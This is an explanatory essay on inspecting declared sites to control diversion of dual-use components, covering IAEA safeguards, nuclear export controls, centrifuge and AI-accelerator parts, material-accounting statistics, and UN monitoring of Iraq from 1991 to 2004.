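# Inspecting declared sites to control the diversion of dual-use components

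## What inspectors of a declared site can check

All the checks described here begin at a declared site, which is a place that a state or company has reported to an inspecting body and opened to its checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, inspection and monitoring, together called safeguards, to verify that states use nuclear material peacefully. A state tells the agency what nuclear material it has, in what form and where. Inspectors then count and measure the material at those places and compare the results with the state's reports. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention use a similar method. US officials visit foreign buyers of AI chips, and some researchers want inspections of the data centres where such chips run.

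Inspectors compare a site with its declaration, which does not reveal undeclared parts kept elsewhere. Suppose a state declares a hall with 1,000 gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors count 1,000, the serial numbers match the list and the seals are intact. Meanwhile, a trading company has imported parts for another 1,000 machines, and a workshop in a different town is assembling them. The inspectors' report on the hall is still accurate. The trading company and the workshop form an undeclared channel, which is any route of production, purchase or shipment that nobody has reported to the inspecting body.

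Safeguards specialists distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* defines a declaration as correct if it accurately describes the types, quantities and locations of the declared material, and complete if the state has left out nothing that belongs under safeguards. An inspector can check correctness item by item at the declared site, but can't establish completeness there because the state may have left out material held elsewhere.

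Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, write that every version of the system assumes that a state breaking its obligations will leave physical anomalies or anomalies in its records, which inspectors should be able to detect. If inspectors find none, the IAEA may conclude that the state is complying. That inference is fairly strong for a storeroom that inspectors have just counted, but for a whole country its strength depends on where they looked and what tools they used. The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 reflect this difference. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear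 material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there were any undeclared material or activities.

### Removal, undeclared supply and misuse

Diversion is the movement of controlled goods or material from their declared use or place to a forbidden or unreported one. For its comprehensive agreements, the IAEA (2022) defines it more narrowly as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, inspectors who find material missing do not have to show that it went into a bomb. Export officials also use the word for equipment, such as a machine tool that a buyer passes to a customer whom the seller's government would have refused.

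A programme that wants controlled items can get them, or the benefit of them, by three routes.

Someone may remove material or equipment from a declared site all at once or in small amounts over months, which the IAEA calls abrupt and protracted diversion. This is the route that inspectors can see directly, because a declared item is missing. They may still miss it if the operator conceals the removal. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsifying records, tampering with cameras and seals, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors have left. Much of nuclear accounting exists to defeat these methods.

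In **undeclared production or import**, the item never enters a declared site, or enters one only after it has become part of something else. Inspectors can discover it there only by accident or inference, for instance if invoices refer to a supplier that nobody has mentioned. They need another source of information to know which building to ask about.

Equipment can be misused without leaving the place where it was declared. The IAEA gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium targets into a reactor under safeguards, irradiates them to make plutonium and takes them out again. The reactor is still in place afterwards, and the declared fuel may be too. To detect the misuse, an inspector would have to arrive while the targets were inside, or find a trace of the operation in a camera record, a sample or the reactor's power history. Misuse of a computer processor is even harder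 to detect, since it can run a forbidden calculation in its declared rack and show no visible change afterwards.

A count at a declared site is a direct check for removal, a partial check for misuse that needs extra instruments, and almost no check for undeclared supply. A state can also combine these methods. In one path the IAEA describes, a state diverts declared spent fuel, extracts the plutonium in an undeclared run at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared location. Inspectors have the best chance of observing this directly at the start, when the spent fuel goes missing. They lose that chance if the state also produced the fuel in secret.

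The agency's three objectives for states with comprehensive agreements closely match these routes. They are to detect diversion of declared material at declared facilities, undeclared production or processing at those facilities, and undeclared material or activities "in the State as a whole".

### Safeguards and export controls

Safeguards verify how a state uses what it has, while export controls govern whether a foreign buyer can acquire something. Different institutions run the two systems.

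The IAEA runs nuclear safeguards under an agreement with each state. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), a state with a comprehensive agreement accepts safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in its peaceful nuclear activities, and the agency has both the right and the obligation to ensure that they apply. Those terms cover uranium, thorium and plutonium in various forms, but not steel. A comprehensive agreement covers equipment mostly through the design of a facility. The state describes the plant, and the agency lists the equipment essential to its operation. Centrifuge parts in a warehouse contain no nuclear material and belong to no facility, so they do not appear in the accounts kept under a comprehensive agreement alone.

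Export controls require exporters to apply for a government licence before shipping certain goods. For nuclear goods, the common rules come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of supplier governments that had 48 members in 2019. Its guidelines divide exports into items exclusively for nuclear use and nuclear-related dual-use items (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). A dual-use component is a part or machine that has legitimate civil uses but can also be used in a controlled programme. Suppliers call the list of exclusively nuclear items the trigger list, because a sale triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The IAEA publishes the guidelines at the request of member states, which causes some confusion about who owns them, but it is not a member of the NSG and takes no part in its work.

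The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) does not license exports itself. Its guidelines are not legally binding, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, and each government decides on its own exports. A government that refuses a sale tells the other members, so that the buyer cannot simply turn to one of them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) licenses exports of nuclear equipment on the trigger list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, including AI chips. BIS also updates the US export regulations to include changes agreed by the NSG, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in its notice *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*.

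Under the dual-use guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), a supplier government should obtain two things before approving a sale: the end-user's statement of the intended uses and locations, and an assurance that neither the goods nor any replica will be used in a nuclear explosive activity or an unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity. The licensing officer should ask whether the equipment suits the stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchases. Governments should also require a licence for unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear explosive activity.

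Export licensing decisions are made before delivery. The end-user's statement is in effect a small declaration of where and how the goods will be used, but there is usually nothing at that place to inspect when the decision is made. Some governments follow up with end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that shipped goods are where they should be. Export controls also apply only to exports. A workshop that makes its own bearings from local steel and sells them to a customer in the same city needs no export licence for them, although it may need foreign machines to make them.

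### The parts of a gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge is a thin cylinder that spins very fast in a vacuum. The spinning moves the heavier molecules of uranium hexafluoride gas towards the wall, while the lighter ones, which contain the fissile isotope uranium-235, stay nearer the axis. Each machine separates the gas only slightly, so an enrichment plant links many thousands of them in groups called cascades, and a programme needs many copies of the same parts.

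The Federation of American Scientists' *Engineering Considerations for Gas Centrifuges* explains that the top speed of the rotor tube, the spinning cylinder, depends on the ratio of its material's strength to its density. Designers therefore use maraging steel (a very strong nickel steel), high-strength aluminium alloys or carbon fibre. A finished rotor tube has few plausible customers outside enrichment, but aircraft makers buy all of these materials, toolmakers use maraging steel, and carbon fibre goes into bicycles. The flow-forming machines that can shape a metal tube also make parts for ordinary industry. The NSG's trigger list therefore covers the finished tube, while its dual-use list covers maraging steel, aluminium, fibres and flow-forming machines, with technical limits that exclude most everyday grades and models.

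Bellows are short, corrugated cylinders that join several rotor tubes into a longer rotor. Metal bellows are common in plumbing and vacuum equipment, but those with walls no more than 3 mm thick, made of one of the rotor materials and with a rotor's diameter, are much more specialised.

Bearings hold the rotor in place at each end. A ring magnet steadies the top without contact, and a hardened steel pivot at the bottom turns in a small cup mounted on a damper. Ring magnets are common in loudspeakers and motors, and magnetic bearings support the shafts of some industrial pumps and compressors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* control bearings "especially designed or prepared" for centrifuges. Whether a bearing meets that test depends on the purpose of its design, which an inspector or customs officer may have trouble establishing from the part itself.

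Frequency converters supply the current that drives the motors. Mains electricity alternates at 50 or 60 hertz, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group's threshold for centrifuge converters is 600 hertz, with frequency control better than 0.2 per cent. Converters are probably the most thoroughly dual-use of the four parts. Factories use them to set the speed of pumps, fans and machine tools, mostly at lower frequencies, though some high-speed spindles need similar equipment. The dual-use list also covers software and encryption keys that unlock the performance of converters sold below the control limits. Two converters with the same label may therefore have different capabilities, and the difference may not be visible from outside.

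For many of these parts, quantity is a better clue than appearance. The stationary parts of a centrifuge are "not difficult to fabricate", according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and contain no unique materials, but a plant needs so many of them that the number can indicate the end use. An order for 5,000 pivot bearings is much harder to explain than an order for one. A buyer who understands this will split the order among several firms so that no single supplier sees the total.

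### The parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The die at its centre is a single piece of silicon, cut from a wafer, with the circuits that do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the die so that data can reach it quickly. The package joins the die and memory on a shared base and provides the connections to the outside. One or more packages go onto a circuit board with power and network connections, and the boards go into a server, the metal case that slides into a data-centre rack. Nvidia's H100, for example, has one large die and five working stacks of HBM, and a common type of server holds eight H100s.

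Parts further from the die have more ordinary uses. Some dies go into both gaming graphics cards and data-centre products, but the H100's die does not go into gaming cards. HBM also goes into supercomputer processors and some network equipment, although AI accelerators are now its main market. The factories that assemble these packages also package other high-performance processors. Most of the parts on the boards and in the servers are found in any data centre, including power supplies, fans, network cards and general-purpose processors.

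The comparison with centrifuges is weaker for finished accelerators, because these are still dual-use. Once rotor tubes are assembled into a working centrifuge, they can only separate isotopes, whereas an H100 can both analyse hospital scans and simulate weapons with no change to the hardware. Inspectors may be able to use its shape and serial number to establish what it is and perhaps who bought it, but not what it computes.

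The layers also make counting harder. An inspector who counts only the servers listed in a declaration may miss a board removed from one of them, and counting boards requires opening the cases. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem with equipment that contains controlled parts. Under the dual-use guidelines in the IAEA circular, an uncontrolled product should not be used to export a controlled component if that component is the product's principal element and a buyer could feasibly remove it. Governments are to weigh quantity, value and technical know-how when deciding whether a component is the principal element. As of 2019, they still had not found a definition of separate component parts that all of them could use.

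## Counting nuclear material at declared facilities, 1957–1990

When the IAEA was founded in July 1957, exporting countries had already worked out the basics of nuclear inspection. Suppliers of reactors and fuel required buyers to promise peaceful use, and some sent their own inspectors to check records, take samples and make measurements, according to Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020). The suppliers gradually handed this work to the new agency. The agency's first inspection job, in 1959, was a Japanese research reactor with Canadian uranium. In 1961 its Board of Governors approved general rules for small reactors, published as Information Circular 26 (INFCIRC/26).

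### From single projects to whole countries

INFCIRC/66 replaced the IAEA's earlier safeguards rules in 1965. By 1968 the IAEA had extended it to plants that make reactor fuel and to reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to extract the plutonium. Under an INFCIRC/66 agreement, safeguards applied to particular items, such as an imported reactor, its fuel, or a supply of heavy water, and to any plutonium made with them. A state could lawfully run a second reactor outside safeguards if no agreement covered it.

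The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from March 1970, greatly broadened coverage by requiring every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A committee of nearly 50 states took 82 meetings to turn this obligation into a standard text, which the IAEA published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. The comprehensive agreements described earlier follow that text. By the beginning of 1990 the treaty had 141 parties (Müller, 1990, *Prospects for the fourth review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). The safeguards staff grew from 56 in 1969 to 282 in 1979 (Zahradnik, 2011, *The IAEA and its Safeguards System*).

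The new agreements covered a whole country but focused on nuclear material, whereas INFCIRC/66 had allowed safeguards on equipment itself. The NPT refers to preventing the diversion of "nuclear energy", yet it applies safeguards only to nuclear material. Carlson and colleagues found no recorded reason for the difference. They think the drafters probably chose what the IAEA could verify at the time, and add that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without nuclear material.

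### How much, and how soon

The technical aim of safeguards under INFCIRC/153 is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. INFCIRC/153 does not define "timely" or "significant". A panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, proposed figures for both in 1977. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, notes that the panel offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and that the IAEA never accepted them as requirements.

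A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing and manufacture. The timeliness goal is the longest a diversion should go undetected. The panel based this goal on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. Estimates of the conversion time assume that the state has already built the secret workshops it needs, practised with substitute materials and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb.

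| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Separated highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | About 1 year | 1 year |
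| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | About 1 year | 1 year |

Critics have attacked both sets of figures. Cochran estimates that a skilled designer could get a 20-kiloton explosion from 3 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, and a less skilled one from 6 kg. He and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut to about an eighth. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, partly agreed in Physics and Society (1990), a newsletter of the American Physical Society. He wrote that the 8 kg figure is based on a bare sphere of plutonium, and that a design that reflects neutrons back into the metal might need only 2 or 3 kg. But the figure also does not account for the unhelpful isotopes in plutonium from power reactors, which make a simple bomb harder to build.

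Cochran accepts the conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal, because Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He is puzzled that the timeliness goal is a month. An inspector who met that goal could still arrive after the weapon parts were finished. Late detection may deter a state that fears the consequences, but it gives other governments no time to stop the work.

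### From the plant's design to the inspection

Safeguards at a facility start with its design. The state completes a questionnaire about the layout, the equipment and the flow of material, and inspectors visit to check the answers. Analysts then work out how an operator could remove material and hide the loss. Higinbotham, Fishbone and Suda describe a trial of the IAEA's method for this analysis at a medium-sized reprocessing plant. They asked which inspection procedures would expose each conceivable diversion scheme. The state and the agency record the agreed procedures in a facility attachment.

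The facility is also divided into material balance areas. A 1980 IAEA description of the agency's safeguards on fuel-cycle facilities defines these as areas where all material entering or leaving can be measured, and where the stock can be determined when necessary. Material is measured at key measurement points, where it is in a convenient form, such as a tank of well-mixed solution or a row of sealed cans.

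The operator keeps a ledger for each area. Starting from a measured stock, the operator adds receipts and subtracts shipments to get the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The national authority reports these figures to the IAEA, which keeps parallel accounts. Inspectors compare the reports with the ledgers at the plant. The agency also matches shipments with receipts, so a can of plutonium oxide that leaves one plant has to appear in the accounts of another.

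Next, inspectors check the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, read their serial numbers and use radiation detectors to confirm that the assemblies contain uranium. In a storage pond they can look for the Cherenkov glow, a faint light that irradiated fuel gives off under water. These measurements leave the item intact and are called non-destructive assay. Chemical analysis is often more precise. For this, inspectors send samples of powder or solution to the IAEA's laboratory or a partner national laboratory.

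Inspectors can't stay at every site all year, so they use seals and cameras, a method called containment and surveillance, to find out whether anything moved while they were away. A seal on a container shows whether someone has opened it, and a camera above a pond records the movement of fuel. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, inspectors have what they call continuity of knowledge and can rely on their earlier count instead of repeating it. But an intact seal only shows that the contents have not changed since that count, so it can't reveal an error in the count itself.

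Comprehensive agreements provide for three types of inspection. Ad hoc inspections check a state's first report and its international shipments of material. Routine inspections take up most of the effort. In these, inspectors may visit only strategic points, the places in a facility that the state and the IAEA have agreed on, and the agreement limits the frequency and intensity of the inspections. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if it considers the information from the state and from routine inspections inadequate.

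According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Enhancing the Traditional IAEA Safeguards Regime* (1995), governments could also reject any proposed inspector for any reason, and nearly all governments, including that of the United States, had rejected some. Iraq reportedly let only Soviet and Hungarian nationals carry out inspections in the five years before Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

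### How many items to measure

A store may hold hundreds of cans, and inspectors rarely have time to measure them all. They can work out how many to check from the number a diverter would have to falsify.

Suppose the declaration lists N cans, of which d are false, because someone has emptied them or filled them with something else. The inspector picks n cans at random and would recognise a false one on measuring it. The first false can escapes if it is among the N − n cans left unmeasured, which has a probability of (N − n)/N, or 1 − n/N. For the others the chance is slightly lower, because each false can that escapes takes up one of the unmeasured places. The chance of missing all d is therefore at most, and usually close to:

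(1 − n/N)^d

Let β be the chance of missing them all that the inspectors are willing to accept. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for n gives the sampling rule:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

In a store of 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, a diverter has to empty four to get 8 kg, so d is 4. The IAEA usually aimed for a detection probability of 90 or 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, β is 0.05 and its fourth root is about 0.47, so the inspectors must measure 106 cans. If each can held 8 kg, the diverter would have to empty only one, and the inspectors would have to measure 190.

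The diverter could instead take 200 grams from each of 40 cans. A random sample of only 15 cans would then probably include at least one that had been tampered with, but the instrument must be accurate enough to detect that a tenth of the contents is missing. Inspectors can deal with both strategies by checking many cans quickly and measuring a few precisely.

The rule works well for fuel assemblies and sealed cans, and it would work equally well for centrifuge rotors or computer servers. But it depends on N, which comes from the declaration. If a 201st can is in another building, the inspectors cannot select it, whatever β they choose.

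### Material unaccounted for

Counting is not enough in a plant that handles powder, gas or solution, because there are no fixed items to count. There, the operator has to stop or run down the process, measure everything in the material balance area and compare the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

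If a fuel factory starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg, it should have 140 kg left at the end. If it can find only 137 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Someone may have stolen the missing 3 kg, but it may also be stuck in the pipes or mixed with the waste, or it may never have existed if a scale gave a slightly wrong reading when the material arrived. To interpret the figure, inspectors need to know how much MUF could result from measurement error alone.

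At a large reprocessing plant, the measurement error is much bigger than a bomb's worth of plutonium. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has an uncertainty of 1 per cent. The standard deviation of the material unaccounted for is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody takes anything, roughly one year in three will show an apparent loss or gain of more than 80 kg.

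The inspectors must choose the level of MUF that triggers an alarm. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, they must set the level 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. A diversion of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

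Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published this criticism in 1990. He put the detectable loss at Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant planned in Japan, at 246 kg, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). Lovett reported in *Physics and Society* that the IAEA used a similar figure, judging the operator's accounts against a goal of 250 kg for a plant handling four tonnes of fuel a day. He added that inspectors were checking for falsified data at the 8 kg level, which made little sense if honest accounts could be wrong by far more.

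Smaller plants had similar trouble. A plutonium fuel factory that opened at Tokai in Japan in 1988 had about 69 kg unaccounted for by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where the work was done, but the instrument for measuring this residue had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and had reduced the figure to under 10 kg by November 1996, Lyman writes. National control systems did no better. Around the start of the 1980s, the US congressional audit office, GAO, found that even the federal government's own reprocessing plants couldn't assure timely detection of diversion.

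### The IAEA's replies

The IAEA did not claim that annual accounts alone could reveal the loss of 8 kg from a large plant. It treated this "significant quantity" as a guideline and adopted looser goals for large plants, which it thought accountancy could meet. Lyman objects that this only lowered the standard to what accountancy could achieve. In the mid-1980s the IAEA also decided not to tighten the 250 kg goal as instruments improved, because it thought this would penalise operators who measured well. Lovett thought that about 75 kg was already achievable.

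A better response was to calculate material balances more often. In 1980 the IAEA wrote that where frequent stocktaking would seriously hamper a plant, inspectors should instead frequently assess the quantities inside it. Engineers developed this into near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator estimates the plutonium in the running process every few days from the volume and concentration of solution in the buffer tanks.

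A plant processing 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would handle about 160 kg in each of 50 working weeks. If the only error were a 1 per cent uncertainty in measuring that flow, or 1.6 kg, the detection threshold would be 3.3 times as large, about 5 kg, and a sudden theft of 8 kg might be detectable. Errors in measuring the plutonium still in the tanks raise the threshold. Lovett cites a more careful estimate of 18 kg for a one-week balance and 24 kg over a year, still assuming 1 per cent uncertainty, and he thought that better measurements could reduce the figure to 8 kg.

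Slow diversion is harder to catch because a thief who takes 8 kg over 50 weeks removes only 160 grams a week, far below the threshold of any weekly alarm. Statisticians therefore test whether the slope of the running total of material unaccounted for (MUF) has changed. This can reveal a theft that begins partway through the year. But if a scale has always read 1 per cent too high, the same error enters every balance, and calculating the balance more often does not remove it.

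Inspectors can also use process monitoring, tracking tank levels, flows and valve positions for signs of an undeclared transfer. An operator who falsified one reading would have to make the others agree with it. The IAEA combined such data with seals and cameras and installed more of its own instruments. But it often had to share the operator's equipment, so it needed ways to check that the readings were genuine. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) noted that automation could also make material less accessible for verification because it was handled remotely.

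Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on reprocessing safeguards, believed that most of the remaining obstacles were political and called the agency "at best an indifferent supporter" of the work. Later experience was less encouraging than his figures. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The operator had described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. The first warning did come from the accounts, in March 2005, but only after eight months, according to Lyman, even though nobody at Thorp was trying to hide the loss, as a diverter would.

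### Why the accounts left out components

Centrifuge plants show how the system dealt with equipment. For years, inspectors' access to the cascade halls, where the machines stand, was unsettled because operators feared for their trade secrets. Between 1981 and 1983, six countries with an interest in the technology worked with the IAEA and the European safeguards inspectorate on a compromise. Inspectors would make between four and twelve unannounced visits a year to plants up to a certain size, and operators would have to admit them to the halls within two hours. Inspectors would look for changes in the pipework and use radiation detectors to check for highly enriched gas. David Swindle, who had advised the project, reported in Physics and Society that seven years later the Dutch and German operators and governments were "still investigating the technique".

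Inspectors made these visits to establish what the plant was doing with its uranium. The agency kept no comparable account of rotors and bearings. It also couldn't verify a plant's total enrichment capacity, according to an analysis by Miller that Cochran quotes, so an operator could understate it and run undeclared uranium through the machines between inspections. Parts kept outside a declared plant did not appear in the agency's accounts at all.

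The NPT covers components in Article III.2, which forbids parties to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved will be under safeguards. In 1974, a group of suppliers known as the Zangger Committee, after its Swiss chairman, published a list of the goods concerned. That same year, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its own guidelines in 1978.

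These early lists set conditions for certain exports but did not create a register of the exported parts. If a buyer imported rotor tubes, the IAEA could inspect the uranium processed in them once the buyer declared a plant. Until then, no inspector was responsible for counting the tubes, and if the buyer never declared the plant, the agency had no accounts that would reveal it. The suppliers had no common list of dual-use goods until 1992.

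The system's designers had reasons to think that controlling material would be enough. Every bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and analyse, whereas components are numerous and many have ordinary uses. They also expected some cheating, and the timeliness goals assume that a state already has secret workshops ready to turn diverted material into weapon parts. If those workshops had to get their material from a declared facility, inspectors could hope to detect the loss there without knowing where the workshops were.

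That argument fails if a state can also produce the material in secret, starting from its own uranium ore. Full accounting under INFCIRC/153 begins only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so ore and its early products are largely outside the accounts. A state could mine, purify and enrich uranium at undeclared sites, and the accounts at its declared facilities would still balance. Zahradnik lists this among the limits of INFCIRC/153.

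The IAEA knew about this possibility. Carlson and colleagues explain that officials saw no practical way to detect a wholly separate programme with their existing methods, and considered it politically impossible to look for one. According to an account from the period that they quote, the idea of "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" was universally unacceptable. Officials also expected governments to find secret plants through their own intelligence and tell the agency, which could then investigate.

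The agency's special inspections could include undeclared locations after it consulted the state. But it needed to know which location to ask for, and it had no such information about Iraq's secret sites before 1991, when inspectors began to uncover the country's undeclared programme.

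## Iraq: undeclared work and the monitoring of dual-use equipment, 1991–2004

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the fuel for its research reactors and found it all there, most recently in November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven out the Iraqi army, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 687. It required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its missiles with a range above 150 km, and to give them up under international supervision. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the rest.

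At first Iraq declared no enrichment programme. In late June, an inspection team arrived at a military site near Fallujah as a convoy of trucks was leaving. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the loads, which included calutron parts. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it, so few analysts expected to see it again. In July Iraq admitted that it had worked on calutrons, gas centrifuges and a chemical method of enrichment.

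The main calutron plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and the centrifuge work was at Rashdiya, on the edge of the city. Iraq had declared neither site to the IAEA, and it denied Rashdiya's role until 1995. But its scientists had developed the first calutrons at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the reactors that inspectors visited. They had also irradiated undeclared uranium in one of those reactors and extracted a few grams of plutonium. After invading Kuwait, Iraq prepared to remove the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel before the next inspection, but the war began before it could do so.

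The inspectors' earlier reports on the reactor fuel were accurate, because Iraq had not removed it. Under an INFCIRC/153 agreement, routine inspections covered agreed strategic points, and the neighbouring buildings contained no declared material to check. The calutrons used uranium from outside the declared accounts. Of everything Iraq did or planned at Tuwaitha, only removing the reactor fuel would have left a gap in those accounts. The inspectors would have found that gap at their next visit, possibly too late.

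The IAEA spent several years reconstructing Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. *Letter dated 27 March 1999* (Amorim, 1999) reported the findings of a panel that reviewed the inspections for the Security Council. Iraq had wanted a small arsenal and had generously funded work on every stage from uranium compounds to weapon design, but the IAEA found no sign that it had succeeded. By February 1994 the agency had removed all the weapon-usable material from the country, nearly all of it research reactor fuel.

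Iraqi industry could not have developed centrifuges alone. German engineers sold Iraq centrifuge designs and carbon-fibre rotors, and a German company sold it flow-forming machines. Iraq also bought maraging steel abroad. No common dual-use list was yet in force, so a seller could often export these items lawfully, or with a licence based on a false description of their use. The IAEA had no right to ask about these purchases and no routine way to learn of them.

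### A register of dual-use equipment

The Security Council then created the kind of register that nuclear safeguards had lacked. Resolution 707, of August 1991, demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of Iraq's weapons programmes. Resolution 715, of October 1991, approved plans to monitor Iraq's civilian and military industry indefinitely, so that Iraq could not rebuild what the inspectors destroyed. For two years, Iraq refused to accept resolution 715. Its first declarations under the plans arrived in January 1994, according to the United Nations (1994).

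UNSCOM described its monitoring system in a report of April 1995, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq had to declare its dual-use equipment and activities and update the declaration every six months. UNSCOM then sent a team to each relevant site for a baseline inspection. The team listed the equipment, put numbered tags on the important pieces, installed cameras or other sensors where useful, and wrote a file on the site for later inspectors. From then on, UNSCOM meant to account for every listed item until Iraq had used it up, disposed of it or worn it out.

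Inspectors based in Baghdad went back to the sites, often without notice. They compared the tags with the inventory, reviewed the camera recordings and read the site's records. Iraq had to ask before moving a machine tool with a possible nuclear use. The IAEA assessed whether the machine could help a nuclear programme, and UNSCOM then assessed whether it could help a missile, chemical or biological weapons programme. Both organisations monitored Iraq's flow-forming machines, which can make rocket casings as well as centrifuge rotors.

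The table gives UNSCOM's figures as of April 1995, which do not include the IAEA's separate nuclear monitoring.

| Field | Sites in the baseline survey | Tagged equipment | Cameras and sensors | Visits by resident teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 32 baseline inspections | 182 items, plus the operational missiles | 41 cameras at 15 sites | 178 in about six months |
| Chemical | 57 chemical sites, 17 universities and institutes, 5 military depots | 240 items, of which UNSCOM later had 40 destroyed | 30 cameras at 6 sites, 15 air samplers at 8 sites | 70 since October 1994 |
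| Biological | About 80 sites under monitoring | No total given | 24 cameras at 5 sites | 51, to 20 sites |

By the time the last inspectors left Iraq in 2003, they had tagged thousands of pieces of dual-use equipment, including fermenters and chemical reaction vessels, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2004).

UNSCOM also inspected a random tenth of Iraq's permitted missiles three times a year to see whether anyone had modified them to fly further. A year's three samples would have had about a 27 per cent chance of including a single modified missile, and about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one of five. As with the nuclear stores, these odds apply only to missiles on the list.

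UNSCOM's inspectors also visited other factories to look for equipment that was not on the list. By April 1995 they had flown 550 helicopter missions, and an American U-2 had flown another 243 high-altitude missions for them. In December 1995 UNSCOM reported, in a second United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), that its chemical monitors were still discovering undeclared dual-use equipment.

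The monitoring had a more basic weakness in the biological field. Iraq said its Al Hakam plant made protein for animal feed. UNSCOM had 16 cameras there by April 1995, but they could only show what the plant was making at the time. UNSCOM's suspicions came largely from the plant's design and from purchasing records. Iraq had falsified the end-user certificate for a fermenter, naming a different site and organisation as its destination, so an official who checked that site would not have found it.

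In 1988 Iraq had also imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. It said they were for hospital laboratories, which used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the order would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. Hospitals normally receive growth media in packages of up to 1 kg, because they spoil quickly once opened, but Iraq had bought them in drums of 25 to 100 kg. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tonnes. Iraq claimed that rioters had destroyed the other 17 after the war, along with the paperwork.

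Later in 1995 Iraq admitted to having run a biological weapons programme that included Al Hakam, and UNSCOM then had the plant destroyed. The discrepancy in the purchases was strong evidence even though each drum of media was an ordinary commercial product. No inspector could have found it by counting what remained at the plant.

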